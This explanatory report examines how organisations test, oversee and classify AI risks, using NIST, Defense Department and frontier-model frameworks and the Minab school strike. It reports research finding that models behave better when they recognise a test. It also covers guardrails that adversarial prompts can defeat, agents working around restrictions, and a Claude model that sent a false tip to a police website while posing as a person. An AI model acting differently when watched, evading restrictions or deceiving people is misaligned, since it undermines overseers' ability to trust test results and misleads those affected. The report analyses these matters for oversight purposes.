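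Monitoring can miss errors too. The hospital will notice false alarms quickly, because a radiologist opens each flagged scan and finds nothing urgent. Staff may discover a missed stroke only when the patient gets worse, and they may not trace it back to the system. Radiologists could estimate the number of misses by promptly reading a random sample of unflagged scans, but the sample would have to be large because urgent cases would be rare among them.

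### Why testers should be separate from builders

NIST recommends separating the people who build and use a model from those who verify and validate it. Ideally, those who verify and validate would also be different from those who test and evaluate. NIST says independent review can reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest.

A builder who wants to release a product has a reason to prefer an easy test, but even an honest builder can go wrong by using the same test too often. Suppose a company tries 20 versions of the scan system, each of which misses 1% of urgent scans. Any one version has about a 5% chance of flagging all 300 urgent scans in the test. If the versions' errors are unrelated, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of the 20 flags them all. The company could release that version in good faith and report a miss rate below 1%. A separate tester with 300 new urgent scans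 would probably find misses.

Builders may also overlook the same cases when testing a system that they overlooked when building it. An engineer who did not think of portable scanners when choosing the training data is unlikely to think of them when choosing the test data.

The corresponding outcome in the AI RMF is less strict than complete separation between developers and assessors. Regular assessments should involve independent assessors, internal experts who were not front-line developers, or both. A developer's colleague could therefore qualify, even if the two share a manager who wants the product released. Complete separation also has drawbacks, since a small company may not have enough staff and an outsider may know too little about an opaque model to choose revealing tests.

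### What the defence manuals add

The Defense Department has more formal rules for separating testers from builders. US law requires operational testing of major weapons systems, which means field trials under realistic combat conditions with typical military users. Organisations independent of the developers run these tests. Live-fire testing examines how well a system survives attack and how much damage its weapons do. In December 2024 the department issued Manual 5000.101, which covers both kinds of testing for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The department's February 2025 guidebook covers developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building a system.

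Realistic combat conditions include an enemy, which is the main addition to NIST's more general advice. For a system that looks for missile carriers in drone photographs, testers could have another team hide the carriers under netting or build decoys. Testing with ordinary soldiers can reveal different problems. For instance, a tired operator may start to ignore the system after 50 false alarms, which a test of the software alone would not show.

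The department's directive on autonomy in weapons also requires developers who modify a weapon after operational testing to test it again, to make sure that its critical safety features have not got worse. This protects against a harmful update, but it does not help if the enemy changes its camouflage and the software stays the same.

Repeated testing takes time, and Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of release. Testers would have to run 1,000 trials a day to complete 30,000 in that period. That may be feasible for a model that sorts photographs, but it would be much harder for a field exercise with troops, especially since Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office in 2025.

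### Why more capable models are harder to measure

Testing has also become harder because models have improved. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons doubled about every four months in METR's original results, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

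Such tests need tasks that are hard enough for the models, and people who can be timed doing them. Timing three people on each of 100 40-hour tasks would require 12,000 hours of skilled work, about six years for one full-time employee. According to Newsroom America, METR's updated suite includes much longer tasks than the original, with estimates of how long people would need for them. Using estimates saves time but makes the human baseline that NIST recommends less certain.

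Many important tasks also lack an answer that a computer can check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America presents these results as evidence that models are weaker at judgement than at coding. The results also mean that METR could not simply have the models design harder tests.

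A time horizon is a poor guide to whether a system is safe to deploy. METR counts a task as within a model's horizon if the model succeeds at it half the time, but a hospital could not accept a system that missed half its urgent scans. The measure shows how quickly capabilities are growing, but an organisation still has to test how often a system fails at the task it will be used for.

Some models can also recognise a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people and 50% for guessing. The models date from 2025, so current ones may well be better at this.

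*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the experimenters changed how much the models reasoned this way, awareness of a test made covert misbehaviour less common, and a lack of awareness made it more common. A good test result can therefore underestimate how often a model will misbehave in use.

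The statistical limits do not account for this. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could pass 30,000 trials and still behave badly in real use, because it could recognise every trial as a test. More realistic tests and monitoring after deployment should help. This is much less of a concern for the hospital's scan system, which only sorts pictures, than for a model that can reason about its situation.

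### NIST's 2026 work on evaluation

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical result about guardrails, the rules and filters meant to stop a model from producing prohibited content such as instructions for a biological weapon. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), published in a security journal, gives the proof. According to NIST, it shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt (text written to get around them).

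The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms of a certain kind, if rich enough for arithmetic, leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Adding one of these statements as an axiom leaves others undecided. Similarly, even if a developer blocks every harmful prompt that testers find, there will still be another.

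Vassilev's proof does not show that such prompts are easy to find, and it does not include a method for finding them. It also concerns deliberate attacks, so it can't be used to estimate how often the hospital's system will miss a stroke by accident.

NIST says that the proof supports a move to continuous monitoring and updating, but it does so only in part. The proof shows that developers cannot install perfect guardrails once and then leave them alone. But guardrails with 100 new rules are still a finite set, so the theorem applies to them too. The case for updating is economic. Vassilev wants "red teams", testers who act as attackers, to find weaknesses first so that developers can fix them, until finding a new one costs more than attackers can afford. The proof does not show what that would cost or whether developers can achieve it. Vassilev also recommends preparing to limit the damage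 and recover quickly, which makes sense if some attacks are bound to succeed.

In July, NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). If developers have not seen the data, their models cannot have learned the answers in training, but a good grade would still not show that a model suits a particular hospital.

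NIST is seeking comments on TEVV-Athlon, a method for tests closer to an organisation's own use of AI. UMBC's *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework* describes four stages for designing an assessment around a system's goals and real-world risks. The method is meant to work for many kinds of AI, including agents, and to produce evidence that others can reproduce.

NIST is also preparing a more general standard on testing. Its *Outline* for a first draft covers specific test methods only in an appendix because they are so diverse and, in some cases, immature. Appendix B of the AI RMF called testing standards "underdeveloped" in 2023, and the outline suggests that this is still true of at least some methods.

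### The White House framework for frontier models

The White House has a separate, voluntary framework for testing frontier models, the most capable ones available. It stems from an executive order that asks companies to share powerful new models with the government before public release. On 3 August 2026, an official confirmed that the administration had finalised the framework but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

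Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from people who attended or heard about White House meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models, which people cannot download, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. The government has 30 days to review a model before release, and the tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks are classified. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. This is sensible because later changes could make the results out of date.

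The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had by then sued for its release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce the key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit. In a letter dated 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) says that they include a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government had not published the framework by early November.

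There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, because developers could train their models on published questions and some questions might help attackers. But the government could publish the subjects it tests, the standard for passing and the rules for choosing reviewers without revealing any questions.

The independence of government evaluators is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A political office might want a model released quickly or dislike the company that made it, and either could influence a review. Without the framework, a hospital that buys a reviewed model cannot tell what the government tested or what counted as passing, so it has little reason to reduce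 its own testing.

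## What do the frameworks count as an oversight risk?

Testing never finds every fault, so organisations also rely on people to notice and correct the faults that remain. The frameworks call this oversight, but they use the word for two jobs. One is supervising the system in operation, as a loan officer does when checking a model's refusals with the power to reverse them. The other is organisational oversight, which is supervising the organisation's use of AI, as the bank's managers do when they decide whether to adopt the model, who answers for it and when to withdraw it.

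A bank can review its model well but neglect individual decisions, or do the opposite. If managers review the model every quarter but officers cannot reverse a refusal, a wrongly refused applicant may wait months for anyone to notice. Managers may also never learn that the model keeps refusing self-employed people if officers routinely reverse refusals but nobody counts the reversals.

### Which passages mean which

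| Passage | Who supervises | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF, Appendix C | People working with the system | A clear human role, which may range from making the decision to none |
| AI RMF, Govern 2.3 | Management | Executives who take responsibility for decisions about AI risk |
| AI RMF, Govern 3.2 | Both | Policies that set out who works with AI systems and who oversees them |
| AI RMF, Map 3.4 | People working with the system | Processes for making sure operators are proficient |
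| AI RMF, Map 3.5 | Unclear | Defined, assessed and documented processes for human oversight |
| AI RMF, Manage 2.4 | Mainly people working with the system | Mechanisms, and assigned responsibilities, for overriding or deactivating it |
| "Governable" principle | Unclear | The ability to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves |
| Directive 3000.09, design rule | Commanders and operators | Weapons that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
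| Directive 3000.09, senior review | Management | Approval before development and again before fielding |
| DAGR, risk thresholds | Management | A limit on acceptable risk, and escalation when a system exceeds it |

Map 3.5 is the easiest to satisfy without real supervision. A bank could offer its AI committee's charter as evidence, and an assessor might accept it even if nobody at the bank can stop a wrongful refusal. Manage 2.4 is harder to satisfy with documents alone because NIST calls for the mechanisms to be in use and for the people responsible to understand their duties.

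The "governable" principle does not specify who should be able to disengage a system. A circuit that shuts down a drone when it leaves its permitted area would satisfy the wording even if no person were involved.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) uses both meanings of oversight in a single paragraph. The section created a committee of senior defence officials to plan for AI more advanced than any that exists. The committee's strategy must cover the defence department's governance and oversight of such systems, which is a job for management. It must also assess whether humans will be able to override them, which matters most to the people using them. The committee's report is due by 31 January 2027.

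### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate" judgment

The Defense Department's most detailed rules on oversight are for weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It distinguishes between:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected
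- autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once somebody has activated them
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons, a subset of autonomous weapons that let an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

The directive therefore neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve every shot. It also does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for carrying the phrase over from the 2012 version without clarifying it. Some flexibility is sensible, since the crew of a ship under missile attack may have seconds to respond, while officers planning a strike on a building may have days. But without a definition, an officer who reviews a planned strike for 20 seconds and one who reviews it for two hours can both claim to have followed the rule.

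Other requirements are easier to check. Trained operators must be able to readily understand the controls, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The military services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment. A weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator.

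The directive adds organisational oversight through senior review. Three top officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

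The directive covers only weapons. If a weapon points out possible targets and its operator chooses among them, the weapon is semi-autonomous and the directive applies. But a separate program that only recommends targets, for example by sending a list of buildings to a headquarters, may not count as a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the department should treat software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

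President Trump's June 2026 memorandum gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the version on the department's website is still the one that took effect on 25 January 2023. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would reduce the risks of a rapid update if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026).

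### What a supervisor needs

To supervise a system effectively, a person needs information, competence, time, authority and a working means of stopping it. The EU's Article 14 covers most of these, while NIST and the Defense Department spread them over several passages. Any of them can be missing while a person is formally in charge, as a bank's loan officer might find:

- Information: the officer sees a score of 580 but not the applicant's income, which somebody entered with a zero missing.
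- Competence: the officer sees the income but does not know that the model performs badly for people with irregular earnings.
- Time: the officer has 400 refusals to check in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each.
- Authority: the officer may reverse a refusal but has to justify it to a manager, and takes the blame if the customer fails to repay. Nobody questions an officer who lets a refusal stand.
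- A means of stopping the system: the officer can reverse one refusal at a time, but only the supplier can switch off the model, and its office is closed until Monday.

More of one condition cannot easily make up for a shortage of another. Suppose the officer has the necessary information for 80% of wrongful refusals, is competent to recognise 70% of those, has time to examine half of the ones that remain, and is willing to overrule the model in 90% of the cases left. The officer will correct 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9 of the wrongful refusals, or about 25%. Being willing to overrule the model every time would raise that only to 28%, while having enough time to examine every refusal would raise it to 50%. An assessor should therefore look for the weakest condition before recommending more training or a firmer policy.

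### Automation bias

A supervisor who has everything on that list may still show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. People may miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or make a mistake because the machine recommended it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, studied how often students missed problems while monitoring gauges in a simulated flight. Students without an automated aid noticed 97% of the events that needed a response. Those with an aid noticed only 59% of the same events when it failed to alert them, although their gauges were accurate.

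Experts are also susceptible to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 breast X-rays to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The suggestions' 30% error rate in those 40 cases is far higher than a hospital should accept, so a more accurate system would mislead its radiologists less often.

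In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with prior training in AI, into two groups. Both groups received six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received the model's ordinary advice and scored about 85%. The other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases and scored about 73%, even though the doctors were free to ignore it. Because all the doctors had been trained, the experiment does not show how much worse they would have done without training.

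A little knowledge of AI may make people trust it too much. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat averse to it. Automation bias appeared among those with slightly more knowledge and levelled off among those who knew more still. The participants were members of the public, but the pattern is a reason to test operators after a short course rather than assume it made them better supervisors.

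Tests of the model alone would not reveal any of this. *Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, argues that standard model tests reveal little about how people behave in a military hierarchy under time pressure. Such tests also do not show whether operators gradually lose the skill to do the work themselves. An analyst who has not identified a missile carrier unaided for two years may have the right to overrule the software but lack the skill to judge when to do so.

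### Do oversight rules make matters worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and drew on research into human supervision to argue that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Requiring oversight can also legitimise a flawed system, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person overseeing it. That person may then take the blame for faults that the agency or the supplier should have fixed.

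Suppose a welfare office buys software that wrongly marks many claims as fraudulent. With a human reviewer, the office can say that a trained official makes every decision instead of having to defend the software's accuracy, even if the official confirms 99% of the accusations. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before using the algorithm. This would shift much of the burden of oversight from the official to the organisation.

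Others have found that the results depend on how an organisation designs the human role. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, which supports Green. But when people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either. A supervisor is therefore more likely to help where people know things the system doesn't.

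The order of work also matters. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people that tested several ways to make users think before accepting advice, such as having them decide before they saw it. These methods reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations did. Users gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so an organisation that chose its interface by user satisfaction might choose a less effective one.

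A Swedish trial tested a redesigned role on a much larger scale, among about 106,000 women who had breast screening (Hernström and colleagues, 2025). For half of them, two radiologists read each scan, as usual. For the others, software sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the group with AI support and 262 in the other group. The group with AI support also required 44% less reading work and had almost the same rate of false alarms.

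The Swedish result addresses only part of Green's argument. It shows that a carefully designed human role can work, but the researchers had to run a large trial to find out, and Green wants agencies to produce such evidence. A better role also can't settle whether a welfare office should use software to accuse people of fraud.

Human judgment also needs checking. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position, and Ramos authorised the attack. The platoon fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks an AI that flagged contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome, but opposes letting a machine make the decision in close combat. If an AI that only checks the commander's judgment misses a contradiction,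 the commander is no worse off, unless they take the absence of a warning as confirmation.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) puts the death toll at at least 157, including 120 schoolchildren. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that an internal military investigation and public evidence both pointed to US responsibility. US forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and intelligence software, which includes Anthropic's model Claude.

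Press accounts largely agree that the information about the building was out of date. The school had once been part of a military base. According to Just Security, it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and by 2026 satellite pictures showed it in civilian use. The Defense Intelligence Agency's records still labelled it as part of the base, and officers reportedly used them without checking for changes. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the analyst's note went unseen, partly because the military's computer systems did not communicate with one another.

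Accounts of the part AI played differ. Officials told The New York Times that the mistake was probably an ordinary human error, not the result of new technology. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gives a similar account from interviews with former military leaders, who said the site had probably been on a target list the US compiled over decades and that people would have reviewed it again in the last 24 to 48 hours.

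Later reports gave AI a larger role. In September, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) described an unreleased Pentagon review. The review reportedly named reliance on Palantir's system as a contributing factor, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. The headline goes further than these findings because it mentions only the AI system.

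Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). News Times' *Use of AI for Iran school bombing doesn't violate Anthropic's 'red lines'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that the use of AI in the strike had not crossed the company's "red lines". The Next Web reported that month that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, and that he had said a human makes the final decision.

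The US commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, also said that humans always make the final decision on what to shoot, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Even if a person approved this strike, they may not have had accurate information or time to check it. Military experts told Semafor that the site would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school. That suggests the reviewers had the authority to prevent the strike but did not know the site was a school.

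Nobody has publicly established whether Maven or Claude suggested this target, what the reviewers saw, how long they had, or whether they would have checked newer pictures without AI. The answers would affect the remedy. If officers trusted an old database entry, the military needs to date its records and check them before a strike. If they skipped a check because software had already processed the target, the military also needs to change how people use the software. The Pentagon's review may contain some of the answers, but the Pentagon had not released it when IBTimes UK reported on it in September.

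### When decisions come too fast to review one at a time

According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. Each target may have received more than 86 seconds of attention, since many people can work at once and planners may have reviewed some targets long before. But the total amount of checking still matters. If one person needs 30 minutes to verify that a target's record is current, 1,000 targets take 500 hours, or 21 people working for 24 hours without a break.

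Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them may be unable to keep up. Witnesses similarly told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control as AI reduces the time available to intervene, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Software that finds targets faster could in principle give analysts more time for checking, but not if commanders use the saved time to strike more targets.

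AI agents create the same difficulty in civilian work. Most oversight rules are written for systems that produce an output and leave a person to decide what to do with it, but an agent may take hundreds of actions before anyone checks them. If a bank's agents take 5,000 actions a day and each takes a minute to review, the bank needs about 83 hours of reviewing a day, or more than ten full-time staff. Reviewers who approve each action separately may also miss a harmful pattern. An agent might be allowed to raise a customer's credit limit by £200, but the bank would not want it to do so 50 times in a month for the same customer.

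With a fast system, the harm depends on how long people take to notice a fault. An agent that makes 20 wrong payments a minute will make 300 if nobody stops it for 15 minutes. A limit of two payments a minute would reduce that to 30. Detection can take much longer. In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, it took about two months.

Directive 3000.09 offers a partial model for agents because it limits the time and area in which a weapon may act, and requires the weapon to stop or request an operator's input if it cannot stay within those limits. A bank could similarly cap the amount an agent may spend in an hour and require approval for any payment that it cannot reverse. Officers would then have fewer decisions to review, but much of the protection would depend on managers choosing sensible limits. NIST's Manage 2.4 calls for a way to deactivate a system but doesn't set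 a maximum time for noticing that deactivation is needed. For a fast agent, an assessor should ask what that maximum is and test it with a deliberate fault.

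## Which risks do these categories miss, and where do they overlap?

A good classification of risks passes three tests:

- every risk has a place
- no risk has two places
- all the categories are of the same kind.

The kitchen's food-safety manual sorts dangers into germs, chemicals and foreign objects, which leaves a gap and an overlap. Peanuts in a sauce could kill a customer with an allergy, but they are an ordinary ingredient and don't clearly fit any category. A flake of lead paint fits two, because it is both a chemical and a foreign object. If the manual also listed "dirty hands", its categories would no longer be of the same kind, because hands are a way for germs to reach the food.

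Opacity, testing and oversight are nearly of the same kind, because each is mostly a weakness in control. Many longer lists mix entries of different kinds. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), who work for the AI auditing firm Eticas, complain in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* that such lists put "dataset bias" beside "discriminatory outcomes" and a lack of diversity in the development team. A list that mixes all three does not show which task each entry calls for. An auditor of a bank's loan model, for example, would measure the outcomes, look for the distorted data behind them, and perhaps recommend changes to the team.

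The three groups do poorly on the other two tests. One event can belong to all of them, and many risks belong to none.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the model filled in a form saying it might have information about a case. Police later found the tip in the site's records, labelled as spam and never forwarded to them.

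Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent the tip. Most of the delay seems to have come before Anthropic discovered the incident. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the discovery took more than two months.

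The use of a real police website falls under testing. The model could have filled in the same form on a disconnected copy of the site without misleading anyone. NIST's testing risks are mostly reasons why a test may miss a fault. Here the test itself caused the harm, so an assessor working from NIST's list might not have thought of this risk.

Nobody was in place to stop or notice the tip, which is an oversight problem. Nobody at Anthropic can have approved it in advance, since the company took 81 days to learn of it. An approval step could have stopped the tip. A daily check of the model's actions would have come too late to stop it, but could have cut the delay to about one day.

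The case also involves opacity, because the public explanation is thin. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours it reported to "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. That explanation fits the tip poorly, because the model had to invent a task and carry it out. Sending the form may have been the easiest way to finish. Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, but if it does not know why the model sent the form, only further tests can show whether the change has worked.

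The police could have faced a different kind of opacity, because a detective who read the tip might not have known that a model wrote it. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) describes the model as posing as a person who might have information.

NIST's seven characteristics do not give the incident a single place either:

- "Accountable and transparent" covers the 81 days in which the police knew nothing.
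- "Explainable and interpretable" covers the missing reason.
- "Safe" covers the lack of a way to step in, although a detective's wasted afternoon would not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- "Valid and reliable" is debatable, because the model did carry out an example task, as instructed.
- "Secure and resilient" describes the police site better than the model, since the site kept the tip away from detectives.

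Overlap is useful for reminding people of risks, since an organisation can list the tip under all three groups and give people three chances to think of it. But when counting incidents, the organisation has to choose one group, or it will count a single tip three times. One workable rule is to choose the group containing the earliest safeguard that could have prevented the harm. For the tip, that safeguard was the choice of website, so the incident would go under testing, with a note about the other two groups.

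Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the cases the company has found so far had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair for the tip because nobody acted on it, although the safeguard that worked was the police's.

### Comparing the groups with the MIT AI Risk Repository

Comparing a short list of risks with a longer one can quickly show what the short one leaves out. The AI Risk Repository has grown from 777 risks in 2024 to 1,725, drawn from 74 taxonomies and frameworks (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026, *The AI risk repository*).

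The researchers sort every risk twice, once by cause and once by subject area, which they call a domain, because a single scheme did not work. In an earlier version, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), they explain that they could not match broad causes, such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake", with narrower entries such as "Noisy Training Data".

The causal taxonomy classifies risks by whether a person or an AI caused them, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether they came before or after deployment. The false tip would probably count as an unintentional act by an AI. Its timing is harder to classify, because Anthropic had already released the model but was using it in a test. Each of the three classifications also includes "other", which leaves no risk unclassified but gives little information about it. The researchers chose "other" for 31%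 of risks when they classified intent.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* divides the domain taxonomy's seven domains into 24 subdomains. The shares in this table come from the March 2025 update, which had 1,612 risks from 65 documents. The matches in the last column are an interpretation.

| Domain | Share of risks | Closest of the three groups |
|---|---|---|
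| Discrimination and toxicity | 15% | None |
| Privacy and security | 12% | None |
| Misinformation | 4% | None |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | None |
| Human-computer interaction | 7% | Oversight |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 19% | Oversight, for one subdomain of six |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | Opacity and testing, for one subdomain each of six |

Only three subdomains closely match one of the three groups. "Lack of transparency or interpretability" (3% of the risks) is about opacity, while "overreliance and unsafe use" (4%) and "loss of human agency and autonomy" (3%) are about oversight. Together they make up about 10% of the database. A broader match could include "governance failure" (4%), which is partly about weak supervision, and "lack of capability or robustness" (9%), which is what testers look for. Even then, more than three-quarters of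 the risks fall outside the three groups.

These shares measure how often writers describe a risk, not how likely or harmful it is. AI welfare accounts for less than 1% of the entries, which could mean that the risk is small or that few people have studied it.

Slattery and colleagues found that the average document covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and even the most thorough covered only 19. The three groups cover three to five, which is below average. But most of those documents tried to list risks, whereas the groups describe ways an organisation can lose control of risks.

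### Risks that remain under good control

Better control reduces some of the risks outside the three groups. A bank's tests can reveal that biased data have made its loan model less accurate for one ethnic group, that its chatbot leaks customers' addresses, or that an attacker can trick the chatbot into leaking them. But the bank still has to collect better data, delete the addresses or strengthen its security. An assessor who looks only for opacity, poor testing and poor oversight may never ask who is responsible for that work.

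Good control of an AI system can make deliberate misuse worse. A fraudster who understands a voice-cloning system, tests it thoroughly and supervises every call will probably steal more money than a careless one.

Misuse also seems to be common. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, classified 133 incidents reported to a public database between May and November 2025. Misuse accounted for 81 (61%) and unreliable outputs for 36 (27%).

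Those figures are rough. Elsewhere, the paper names unreliable outputs and bias as the most common failures, which contradicts the count. Its definition of misuse also includes employees' use of AI without approval, which is arguably a failure of organisational oversight. Huwyler acknowledges that companies may not disclose internal problems such as bias or a gradual loss of accuracy, which would make misuse look more common than it is.

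Understanding, testing and supervising a model better does little to reduce intellectual property risks or environmental harm. If a company trained a model on pirated novels, the novelists would still have a complaint even if the company did all three perfectly. The model would also use just as much electricity.

Some effects on society result from the combined actions of many organisations. Suppose 50 firms in a town each use AI to replace two clerks. Each firm's risk assessment would record a small effect on its own staff, but 100 clerks would be looking for similar jobs in the same town. The MIT repository has subdomains for such effects, including one on inequality and worse employment and one on competition that pushes companies to release unsafe systems. A company may know exactly what it is risking and still shorten its tests because its rivals have done so.

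IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) has categories for many of these omitted risks because it sorts risks by where they originate. The four categories are input, inference (when a trained model is running), output and non-technical. Under this scheme, pirated novels would be an input risk, a trick question that makes a chatbot leak addresses would be an inference risk, and the clerks' lost jobs would be a non-technical risk.

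This arrangement helps a company decide which stage of its work to examine. The "non-technical" category gives nearly every risk a place, but only by grouping very different risks together. The categories can still overlap, since the atlas counts biased records as an input risk and the unfair refusals they lead to as an output risk.

Bagehorn and colleagues say that IBM has used the atlas to start conversations with companies considering AI. A company goes through the risks, plans how to deal with the relevant ones, and records which do not apply. A reviewer can later use that record to see whether the company considered a risk and rejected it or never thought of it. A list with only three headings cannot provide such a record for the risks it leaves out.

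### How Eticas looked for gaps in its own list

Eticas has a taxonomy of 70 risks in ten categories, and the firm compared it with 18 other frameworks in two ways.

Eticas first made a coverage map, with its own published categories as the rows and the other frameworks as the columns. Each cell shows how well a framework matches a category. The map shows, for example, that few frameworks cover AI agents. But it cannot show a category that Eticas lacks, because that category would have no row and so no empty cells.

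Someone packing for a trip could make the same mistake by only checking that each item in their suitcase is on a friend's packing list. They would miss a forgotten passport, which they would notice if they went through the list and looked for each item in the suitcase.

Eticas then checked whether its taxonomy covered the twelve risks in another list, NIST's Generative AI Profile. Galdon Clavell and colleagues chose this list because it is short enough to check in full, sorts risks by what can go wrong, as theirs does, and comes from an authority with no connection to the firm. They found that their taxonomy covered seven of the risks directly and four partly, but had no category for the remaining one, intellectual property.

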